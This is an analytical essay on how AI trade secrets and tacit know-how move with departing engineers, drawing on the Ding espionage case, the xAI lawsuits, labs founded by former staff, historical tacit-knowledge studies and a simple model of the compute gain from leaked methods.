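Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on August 20, 2026. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties and that nothing indicated Ding meant to give secrets to an official. He found that Ding had at most developed a wish to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that bad timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can defeat an espionage charge.

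Under the ruling, an engineer who finds a state customer before copying files commits the greater crime, while one who copies the files first and looks for a customer later may commit only the lesser one. This matters for proliferation because the state could receive the same files in both cases.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Either amount is well below the maximum of $250,000 for each count of theft. The prison term was also far shorter than the ten years a Taiwanese court gave Chen Li-ming for collecting TSMC's data.

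MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction, and WGAU's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the decision to throw out the espionage counts.

### Did anyone build anything from the files?

Ding apparently never shared or used the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them to his personal account. When his lawyers asked for three months of home confinement instead of prison, they cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)).

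Zhisuan was tiny. Ding registered it in October 2023 and hired two full-time employees and one part-time. The next month he signed a deal with MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator whose standard terms were $300,000 for 7% of a company. At its Demo Day he told investors that he would copy and upgrade Google's platform of tens of thousands of chips. Even a cluster of 10,000 chips, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, would cost

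10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million,

or a thousand times the incubator's standard investment. The state-owned company in Shanghai had talked of adding 10 million yuan, which is about $1.4 million.

So far this supports the limited-value view, but Ding had very little time. In late December someone told Google about his Demo Day talk, and the FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. The experts at the trial disagreed about what a recipient with money could have done with the documents. The government's witnesses said the files would let their holder skip huge parts of the design work on a supercomputer that Google had taken more than ten years to build. Steve Novak, the defense's expert, found it very implausible that anyone could reproduce the system, or any part of it, from those 105 documents. Ding's list of prospective customers included Sugon,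 a state-owned supercomputer maker whose engineers could have made far better use of a partial design than three people in a new office.

His job search turned up another obstacle. A recruiter relayed one Chinese company's opinion that Google builds most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it so tightly that its engineers may struggle elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would call this low transferability. Documents about Google's own chips are less useful to a company that has to buy chips from Nvidia or Huawei.

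The US State Department nevertheless concluded that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. On October 19, 2026, it sanctioned the company, the firm that runs MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names all five. For the investment entities, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists a freeze on property under US jurisdiction and bans on nearly all transactions and on significant investment by Americans. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

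The State Department's conclusion is compatible with the judge's, because a company can benefit from a theft without building anything, for instance by raising money on a promise to copy Google. But the executive branch did not have to prove its conclusion to a jury. In practice, the decision mainly affects investors. MiraclePlus could have lost at most a modest stake if Zhisuan failed, but it now has a reason to ask future founders where their technology came from.

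### The Grok 4 presentation

Ding's case provides little evidence about the leakage of training recipes. The two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are more relevant. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, then copied confidential files shortly before resigning, and that he had admitted to taking files when the company confronted him. A court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, and OpenAI said that he never started there.

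The next month, xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026. The complaint accused several former xAI employees of misconduct, including copying source code, but it did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had told them to do it or had used what they took. She allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

The new version relied on xAI's allegation that Li disclosed training methods for Grok 4, its leading model at the time, in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. If that is true, the secret could have reached OpenAI without a file transfer or an employment contract. The method could also have been short enough to fit on a few slides. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said publicly that it had greatly increased the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning. The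 general approach was therefore public, but the details that made it work at that scale could still have been secret.

Lin dismissed the trade-secret claims again on June 15, 2026, this time for good. She would not treat an employer's questions about a candidate's past work as a request for secrets. Interviewers for skilled jobs nearly always ask such questions, because past work best shows what a candidate can do. An employer is liable for acquiring a secret only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the candidate obtained it improperly or is breaking a duty by revealing it. If asking about past work were enough to make an employer liable, no laboratory could safely interview anyone from a competitor.

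In the same interview, Ruth might be asked how she would rescue an unstable training run. She could describe how she narrows down the cause, which is skill, or she could recite the learning-rate schedule from her old laboratory, which is probably a secret. The question is innocent, but the interviewer hears whatever she discloses. An employer that interviews 20 engineers from a competitor and hires two has heard presentations from all 20. Lin's ruling protects ordinary recruiting, but secrets can still leak through interviews unless candidates and interviewers police themselves.

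### What the dismissal left undecided

When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would plausibly amount to a violation of the law by that defendant. Lin's ruling therefore ended the dispute over those claims in her court without deciding whether Li's presentation contained secrets or whether anyone at OpenAI learned anything from it. No jury compared OpenAI's training methods with xAI's. The ruling also did not decide the separate suit against Li.

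Valeo's suit against Nvidia got further because the video call had given Valeo a specific reason to suspect that Nvidia had its code. Plaintiffs rarely have such specific grounds for suspecting that a competitor has used a remembered method. Any proof would be in the competitor's configuration files and meeting notes, which a plaintiff may need to see before it can write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss.

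The dismissal is therefore little reason to doubt that OpenAI learned xAI's methods from Li, and the complaint is not evidence that it did. The case mainly shows what xAI believed and what a court would require.

Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI and the countersuit that followed in November concern consumer hardware. They have little to do with frontier models, but they give a sense of scale, since OpenAI says it has hired 400 people from Apple. If 1% of them brought something secret, a hypothetical figure, then stopping those four people with a one-year noncompete that covered everyone would have kept all 400 out of their new jobs for a year.

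### Laboratories founded by leavers

The best evidence that departing engineers can transfer capabilities through their knowledge alone comes from cases where their former employers did not sue. Several groups have left a leading laboratory, raised money and trained a competitive model from scratch. As far as outsiders know, none of them took any model weights.

Anthropic is the clearest example. Its founders included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Both had published their main results before they left. The company raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, and rented its computing power. It had a working version of its Claude model by summer 2022 and released one in March 2023. Claude came second to OpenAI's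 GPT-4 in early rankings based on users' preferences.

Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found the French company Mistral in April 2023. Mensch had helped develop Chinchilla, the rule for balancing model size against training text. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Llama, Meta's first widely used language model. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks, before it had a product. In September it released a small model that beat a Llama model almost twice its size, and in December it released a larger one, Mixtral, that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most standard tests.

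Elon Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers and engineers, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The company was well funded. Its second major model, Grok-2, came close to the best models of August 2024. For its third model, xAI built a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months, and the model briefly led a popular ranking in February 2025.

In the table, a model is competitive if its scores on public tests came close to those of a leading model no more than about a year old. DeepSeek, which did not grow out of an American laboratory, is included for comparison.

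| Laboratory | Founded | First competitive model | Time taken | Capital by then | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 26 months | At least $704 million | Rented |
| Inflection | Early 2022 | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | About 24 months | About $1.5 billion | Thousands of Nvidia chips |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 months | More than $6 billion | About 20,000 Nvidia chips |
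| Mistral | April 2023 | Mixtral, December 2023 | 8 months | €490 million | Rented |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 17 months | Funded by its founder's hedge fund | Hardware spending estimated at well over $500 million |

Mistral took only eight months, compared with years for SMIC, but it had an easier target. GPT-3.5 was already a year old, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 before Mistral existed. Mistral also started after Meta had published a good deal about Llama, whereas Anthropic had to work out more for itself. The founders' private knowledge probably shortened the work, but the table cannot distinguish its effect from that of public information.

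Comparing Mistral with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, provides limited evidence. Aleph Alpha began in 2019, four years before Mistral, and announced $500 million of funding in November 2023, though much of that was money for research rather than equity. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had worked at Apple, but the company had no group from a frontier language-model team comparable to Mistral's. It fell behind, and in 2024 it shifted from building its own leading models toward helping customers use AI. The two companies differed in strategy as well as staff, and a single pair cannot prove that staff made the difference. Still, a long head start and access to the same published papers were not enough for Aleph Alpha to keep up.

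### What a founder could and could not bring

Yi Tay left Google in 2023 to help found Reka, a small start-up that raised about $60 million. In an essay the following year, he gave one of the few first-hand accounts of training a model outside Google. Reka could not afford the systematic experiments that a large laboratory does before a big training run, so its team tried only a few small experiments and relied on intuition from earlier work to choose settings. In April 2024, Reka released a model that came close to the leading ones on several tests.

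Tay's experience at Google helped him less with the equipment. The clusters Reka rented from different suppliers varied enormously in quality, and some failed every few hours. Tay had hardly used graphics processors before, because Google trains on its own chips, and he missed Google's software. The Chinese company that worried about hiring Ding had predicted this kind of trouble.

Tay's account suggests that his judgment about models carried over to his new company and saved a great deal of computing time, but his knowledge of his old employer's machines was less useful because he no longer had them. Ruth's sense of when a run is going wrong should therefore be useful on her first day, while her knowledge of her old laboratory's tools should mainly help her decide what to build. However, Tay was describing his own success, and a founder whose intuition had failed would have been less likely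 to write an essay about it.

### Stars without the hoped-for result

Other startups had well-known founders and ample funding but achieved much less. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, helped found Adept in 2022 to build AI that operates software. They soon left to start another company. Adept raised about $415 million, never became a leading developer, and in 2024 lost its chief executive and much of its team to Amazon.

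Inflection, whose co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had also co-founded DeepMind, produced a good model. In March 2024, the company claimed that Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of the staff. They had brought enough know-how to Inflection to build the model, but had not found enough paying customers to fund the next one.

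Investors have put a price on this kind of knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Three months later it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, when it had about ten employees. That is

$5 billion ÷ 10 = $500 million

for each of them, with no product and no revenue. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it had released no model by the end of 2025, so outsiders had no means of judging whether the price was sensible.

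Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started in February 2025, raised $2 billion. Its first product, launched that October, was a tool for adapting models released by other developers. A laboratory founded by people who left other laboratories can also lose them to competitors. One Thinking Machines co-founder left for Meta in October 2025, and two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

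Meta has made the largest attempt to buy know-how. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple, some with packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. A few returned to OpenAI within weeks. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the hiring began. Muse Spark brought Meta close to the leading laboratories again, though Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding.

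Meta spent about $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, so it already had the computing power that most recipients lack. It went from a failed release to a model close to the best in twelve months. That is fast, and it fits the containment view's worst case, in which a recipient has ample computing power but is missing some ideas. But the new hires, money and chips did not put Meta in the lead. Meta had also trained large models for years, and it would have tried to fix Llama's problems even without the new hires.

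By the middle of 2025, Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper, several of them to Mistral. It is unclear whether their departure contributed to Llama 4's troubles, because Meta had hired many other capable people in the meantime and nobody has shown what the missing researchers would have done differently. If it did, the case would be good evidence for tacit knowledge, since Meta still had their code, data and notes.

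Apple's experience is less ambiguous. Hiring one senior person did not make up for the company's failure to commit to the same kind of work. In 2018 Apple hired John Giannandrea, who had run both search and AI at Google. It could have paid for any amount of computing power but spent far less on it than its competitors. In 2025 it had to postpone a promised improvement to Siri, and in January 2026 it agreed to build the next version on Google's Gemini models.

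### Between American and Chinese laboratories

Senior people in AI have moved openly between the United States and China for years. In 2014, Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu and ran its research until 2017. Dario Amodei worked in Ng's California laboratory at Baidu, where he helped build a speech recognition system and saw how reliably it improved with more data and larger networks. That observation later shaped his work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so research that Baidu paid for also helped its American competitors. Ng's three years did not make Baidu a lasting leader, and Chinese rivals have since overtaken it.

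More recently, engineers have moved directly to companies near the frontier. Yonghui Wu, who had spent about 17 years at Google and held a senior post at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead basic research on its models. ByteDance already had one of the most popular chatbots in China, a large research staff and a budget for AI equipment that press reports put at around $20 billion a year. In February 2026 it released models that it described as comparable to the best American ones. Wu had been there long enough to have made a difference, but ByteDance could also have made this progress in that time with the resources it had before he came.

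OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu joined Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. He was already known for ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. He published it in 2022, before joining OpenAI, so Tencent could have used it without hiring him. At OpenAI he worked on AI agents, and what he learned there about training them was not available to competitors in published work.

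Yang Zhilin, by contrast, left the American laboratories before they stopped publishing most of their methods. He did research at Google and Meta while earning his doctorate in the United States, then founded Moonshot in March 2023. Alibaba led a funding round of about $1 billion the next year. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, was among the best models with public weights. The training and experience Yang brought home were never secret, so controls on departing staff would not have covered them.

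In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research center, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, usually a university rather than a frontier laboratory.

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, and kept the training method secret. Just over four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, and much of its method. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek's researchers could try o1 like anyone else and see that long reasoning improved results, which suggested a direction for their own work. DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of other companies'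 models. No public evidence connects R1 to anyone who left OpenAI.

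## How much one person can carry, and how long it stays useful

Several laboratories founded by people who had left other laboratories caught up quickly, but nobody knows how much of that speed came from what the founders remembered. Physicists, weapons designers and chip engineers have been changing employers for much longer, and researchers' attempts to measure what they took with them help show how much one person can pass on. How long the knowledge stays useful depends on how fast AI is improving and how far behind the new employer is.

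### Copying a laser

The TEA laser sends an electric discharge through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A defense laboratory in Quebec built the first one, and by the early 1970s physicists elsewhere had read about it and were trying to build their own. The sociologist Harry Collins visited them to find out how they learned. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had made the laser work from published information alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Physicists whose adviser had never built one failed, and even long contact with a successful builder did not guarantee a working copy.

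Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needed a large capacitor very close to its top electrode. A physicist who had visited another laboratory would have seen the complicated metal framework that held the capacitor there, and would have built one too. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires should be, so a physicist who had only the diagram would naturally have put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then have been too long for the laser to work.

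The builders could easily have written down the length of the wire, but they left it out because they did not realize it mattered. Similarly, if asked to describe her old laboratory's training method, Ruth might omit a detail that it depends on, but she might well include that detail out of habit if she set up the run herself. A laboratory that hires her therefore gets more from her than an intelligence officer would get from an interview, because the officer, like the advisers who had never built a laser, would be passing on a description of work he had not done.

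Missing tacit knowledge explains only some of the failures. Some of the laser groups were competitors, who answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more. Western laboratories also took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of that delay. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) adds that the failures caused mistrust between the two sides, and calls the importance of knowledge passed on in person debatable.

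AI research also differs from building lasers because so much of it is software. If a developer publishes its code, settings and weights, an outsider can run exactly the same model. Tacit knowledge matters more when a team has to make a method work on a different cluster or at a much larger scale, or decide what to try next.

### Bomb designers and a remembered centrifuge

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers said that computer models left out some of what happens in an explosion, and that newcomers needed years of working with experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill could die out if countries stopped designing and testing bombs, and that later designers would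 have to reinvent part of it even with all the old documents.

In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists exploded a close copy four years later. The delay is weak evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because they also had to build reactors and make the plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a country needs for a bomb, and a defector brings almost none of it. The list includes nuclear material, processing plants, many kinds of specialist, and institutions that can run a huge construction project.

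Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they already knew that such a bomb was possible, and they never had to build it. Their success suggests that the basic design was hard to keep secret, and is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that making a reliable weapon takes experience.

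The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe carried a strategic technology out of the Soviet Union in his head. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put him to work with other captured Germans and Austrians on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs from the more common kind. His group stood the cylinder on a fine needle and steadied its top with magnets, so it spun with very little friction. Zippe went home in 1956 without his notes. At a conference in Amsterdam the next year, he became convinced that Western researchers were behind, and he went to the University of Virginia, where he rebuilt the machine from memory. He described it in a 1960 report, then returned to West Germany to develop it further.

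European companies based their uranium enrichment industry on centrifuges descended from the one Zippe had rebuilt from memory. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for some of them from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Zippe could do this because one engineer could understand the whole centrifuge, a university workshop could build it, and he had worked on it for about ten years. What he remembered from the mid-1950s was still worth copying 20 years later. Ruth has worked for four years on one part of a much larger system, and many of the system's methods will be out of date within a year or two. Some of what her team knows may not be in any one person's head. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group and which its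 members only draw on. If a training team works like that, hiring one member brings less of the team's knowledge than her share of the headcount would suggest.

### What companies learn by hiring

Economists have tracked the flow of knowledge between companies through patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut's *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999) found that later inventors cited important semiconductor patents from their own region unusually often, but only in some regions, above all Silicon Valley. The paper also traced the careers of more than 400 engineers with major patents and found that knowledge stayed local where engineers moved between local companies. That fits Saxenian's account of Silicon Valley, although companies in a region where people often change jobs probably share ideas in other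 ways too.

Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu then looked at engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), they found that the hiring company was more likely to pick up knowledge from the engineer's old employer when it was less tied to its own earlier technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what it already knew, and when the engineer worked outside its main technical area. By that logic, a frontier laboratory with a strong pretraining team would learn less from Ruth than a company that was new to pretraining but could afford the chips.

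Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal's *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) compared how often a company cited a new recruit's earlier patents before and after hiring her, using similar patents by other people as a control. Citations rose by about 219%, so a company that would otherwise have cited her old patents 10 times now cited them about 32 times. Her colleagues accounted for only about 12 of those 22 extra citations. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own work, and her role remained important for years.

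This suggests that Ruth would pass on some of what she knows, but that much of the benefit would depend on her staying. It also suggests that hiring her away again would recover part of the loss. However, these studies measure how much more a company uses public ideas when it employs someone who understands them. They can't show how trade secrets move, because anyone can read a patent.

Two newer studies follow AI workers directly. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used about 460 million job records to trace hiring by 3,502 American public companies between 2010 and 2023. For each company, they calculated the share of staff who worked on AI at the employers it had hired AI workers from. They then asked whether companies that hired from employers with a higher share had higher sales for the same capital, materials and labor.

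They did, but only slightly. The estimate implies that doubling the AI share at a company's sources goes with about

2^0.005 − 1 ≈ 0.35%

more sales. Wang and colleagues point out that AI workers were only about 0.2% of all employees, against about 2% for information technology workers in earlier studies, and conclude that the effect was two to three times larger relative to the number of people involved. The gain came mainly from hiring people out of companies with few layers of management and a habit of running experiments. Staff there did more varied work and seem to have taken more useful knowledge with them. If that holds at frontier laboratories, an engineer who has seen every stage of training is a bigger loss than one who has seen a single stage.

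Companies that were already improving may also have chosen to hire from AI-intensive places. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by using differences in how strictly states enforce noncompetes, which affect hiring regardless of how good the hiring company is. The effect remained, but most of the workers in their data were applying AI at ordinary companies, and a retailer's sales are weak evidence of what a pretraining engineer could do for a competitor.

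*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves among companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of companies that attracted the most AI workers took 73% of them in 2022, up from about 56% in 2010. A company that became one standard deviation more central in this network was worth about 2.3% more the next year, after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. Investors may have valued what the new staff knew, or simply liked seeing the company attract sought-after people.

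### A simple model of the gain

None of this research measures what Ruth's knowledge would be worth to another AI laboratory. A simple model at least shows what the answer depends on. It gives the recipient's gain in effective compute as

gain = r^(f × (L − t) ÷ 12).

In this formula, r is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and L is the number of months by which the recipient's know-how lags behind that of the laboratory the engineer left. The variable f is the share of the missing know-how that she carries, and t is the number of months that pass before the recipient uses it. The formula applies only while t is at most L.

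Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the recipient is 12 months behind, and Ruth carries half of what it is missing. If it could use her knowledge immediately, the gain would be

3^(0.5 × 12 ÷ 12) = 3^0.5 ≈ 1.73.

The recipient could get the same results as if it had 73% more computing power. If it took four months to use what she knew, it would have found a third of the missing know-how by itself in the meantime, and the gain would be

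3^(0.5 × 8 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.44.

After 12 months, it would have discovered everything she knew when she left, so the gain would be 1, meaning no benefit.

The exponent, before dividing by 12, is the number of months of research the recipient saves. In the example, it is six months initially and four after the delay. This number does not depend on r, so people who disagree about how fast algorithms improve can still agree about how much time a leak saves. That time may be what matters most to a government worried about when a rival will reach a dangerous capability.

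The model makes several strong assumptions. The recipient has to advance at the same speed as the leader and discover things in roughly the same order. Each month's progress has to be equally valuable and equally easy to remember. The recipient must have the people and equipment to use what it learns. Ruth must also learn nothing new from former colleagues after she leaves. Chen Li-ming's requests to his friends at TSMC would break that last assumption because they kept resetting t to zero.

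The model may also understate how long the gain lasts. It compares the recipient's progress with what the recipient would have achieved without Ruth, and assumes the recipient wastes the time she saves. If its researchers spent those six months on unsolved problems, the recipient could keep some of its head start after her knowledge had become useless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' "generative advantage" depends on this happening.

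Nobody has measured f. A half is probably far too high for most engineers at a laboratory with hundreds of researchers. If Ruth carried a tenth, the immediate gain would be 3^0.1, or about 12%. A group could carry more, but its members' knowledge would overlap. If five engineers each knew a random tenth, together they would know

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of what the recipient was missing, which would give a gain of about 57%. Someone in charge of the whole training program might know that much alone. Liang Mong-song, who held such a post in chipmaking, probably did more for SMIC than five process engineers could have done.

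### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of r range from less than 2 to about 60, partly because researchers measure different things. The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, which became about 22,000 times more efficient in total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to perform equally well.

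At that scale, all the tested improvements together gave less than a tenfold gain. Some improvements also overlapped. Their combined effect would have been almost 22-fold if they had been independent, but it measured about eightfold. A recipient that already uses several good methods will therefore gain less from another one than its inventor did.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain most of the historical progress only by assuming that some inventions, chiefly the transformer, become more valuable as models grow. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, illustrates the effect with their measurements. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended such trends to the computing budgets of 2023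 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. They attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to better balancing of model size against data, of which Chinchilla is the best-known example.

The same insight can be worth much more to a recipient with a large computing budget. A departing engineer who has seen the result of a $100 million training run could save a rich competitor from paying for one, while a small laboratory might be unable to use the same fact. Some insights are also harder to find independently, because a small experiment may not reveal that a method works well at large scale. But these conclusions depend on very large extrapolations, because Gundlach and colleagues' biggest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power at which Epoch AI quotes their results.

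Much of the progress in pretraining may have come from data rather than model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined training methods and public data collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made small models 12 times as efficient, while newer designs and training methods made them only 3.7 times as efficient. An engineer can remember which filters improved a data collection, even though she cannot memorize the collection itself. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, and that the main benefit of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

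Other estimates are higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the cost of running open models of a given ability after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold because it includes post-training, where much of the recent progress has been. It gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed to match a level of ability already reached. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay fixed.

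The last column shows the gain if the recipient is 12 months behind, Ruth carries half of the missing know-how, and the recipient uses it immediately.

| Estimate | Progress per year (r) | What it covers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Small models, using public methods and data | 1.25 |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Training methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Known inventions, extrapolated to large models | 1.45 |
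| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Cost of running open models | 1.73 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | All training, including post-training | 3.2 |
| MIRI | 60 | Matching a level already reached | 7.7 |

The figure of 60 looks right for a laboratory trying to catch up, but it is probably too high for what an engineer could bring. Developers who match an existing model can read about it, train on its outputs and design their own model to do well on the same tests. The estimate includes the savings from doing so, which Ruth would not increase. A value between 2 and 10 seems more reasonable, which makes the gain in this example between 1.4 and 3.2.

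### How far behind the recipients are

The other important number is L, the recipient's lag in know-how. L is usually unknown, so people estimate the gap between finished models instead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models, whose weights companies keep to themselves. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

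Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack skills in October. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to another Epoch AI analysis.

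If lags in know-how were the same as these, the 12 months in the example would be too long for most recipients. With threefold progress and an engineer who brings half of the missing know-how, a recipient three months behind would gain 15%, one seven months behind 38%, and one 14 months behind 90%, assuming they used it immediately. If they first needed a new pretraining run, which might take three months, the first recipient would gain nothing and the others about 20% and 65%. Post-training methods would lose less value because a laboratory can apply them to a model it already has.

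However, a lag between models can be very different from a lag in know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Together with threefold better algorithms, that makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, so a developer four months behind has

1 ÷ 15^(4/12) ≈ 0.4

of the leader's effective compute. If it had only a tenth of the leader's actual computing power, its algorithms would have to be four times as efficient as the leader's. Such a developer would be behind in chips and ahead in know-how, and might have little to learn from Ruth.

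More likely, the recipient's best models also benefit from training on other companies' outputs, or the gap between the two companies' largest training runs is smaller than the gap in their total computing power. A frontier laboratory also knows more than its public models show. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Suppose a recipient's public models are four months behind the leader's, but the leader's researchers have been using its next methods internally for another four months. An engineer who leaves then knows about eight months of work that the recipient lacks. If the recipient takes four months to use her knowledge, the gain in the example is about 20%, whereas the public lag alone would imply no gain.

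Individual insights also stay useful for different lengths of time, which an average lag doesn't show. The transformer is still in use after nine years, while Ruth's exact learning-rate schedule may become irrelevant as soon as laboratories change the size of their models. Her judgment about unstable training runs could stay useful longer than both the schedule and the model she learned it on.

### Other ways to learn the same thing

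Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the ways a company with little computing power could stay close to the frontier: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. Such companies have far less to spend than the leaders. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

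Besides hiring people who know a method, a laboratory can learn from publications, gossip, or the mere fact that something works. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. Openly released models spread know-how further. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an explanation its author heard for China's progress, that DeepSeek publishes a nearly leading base model and other Chinese companies improve it through post-training.

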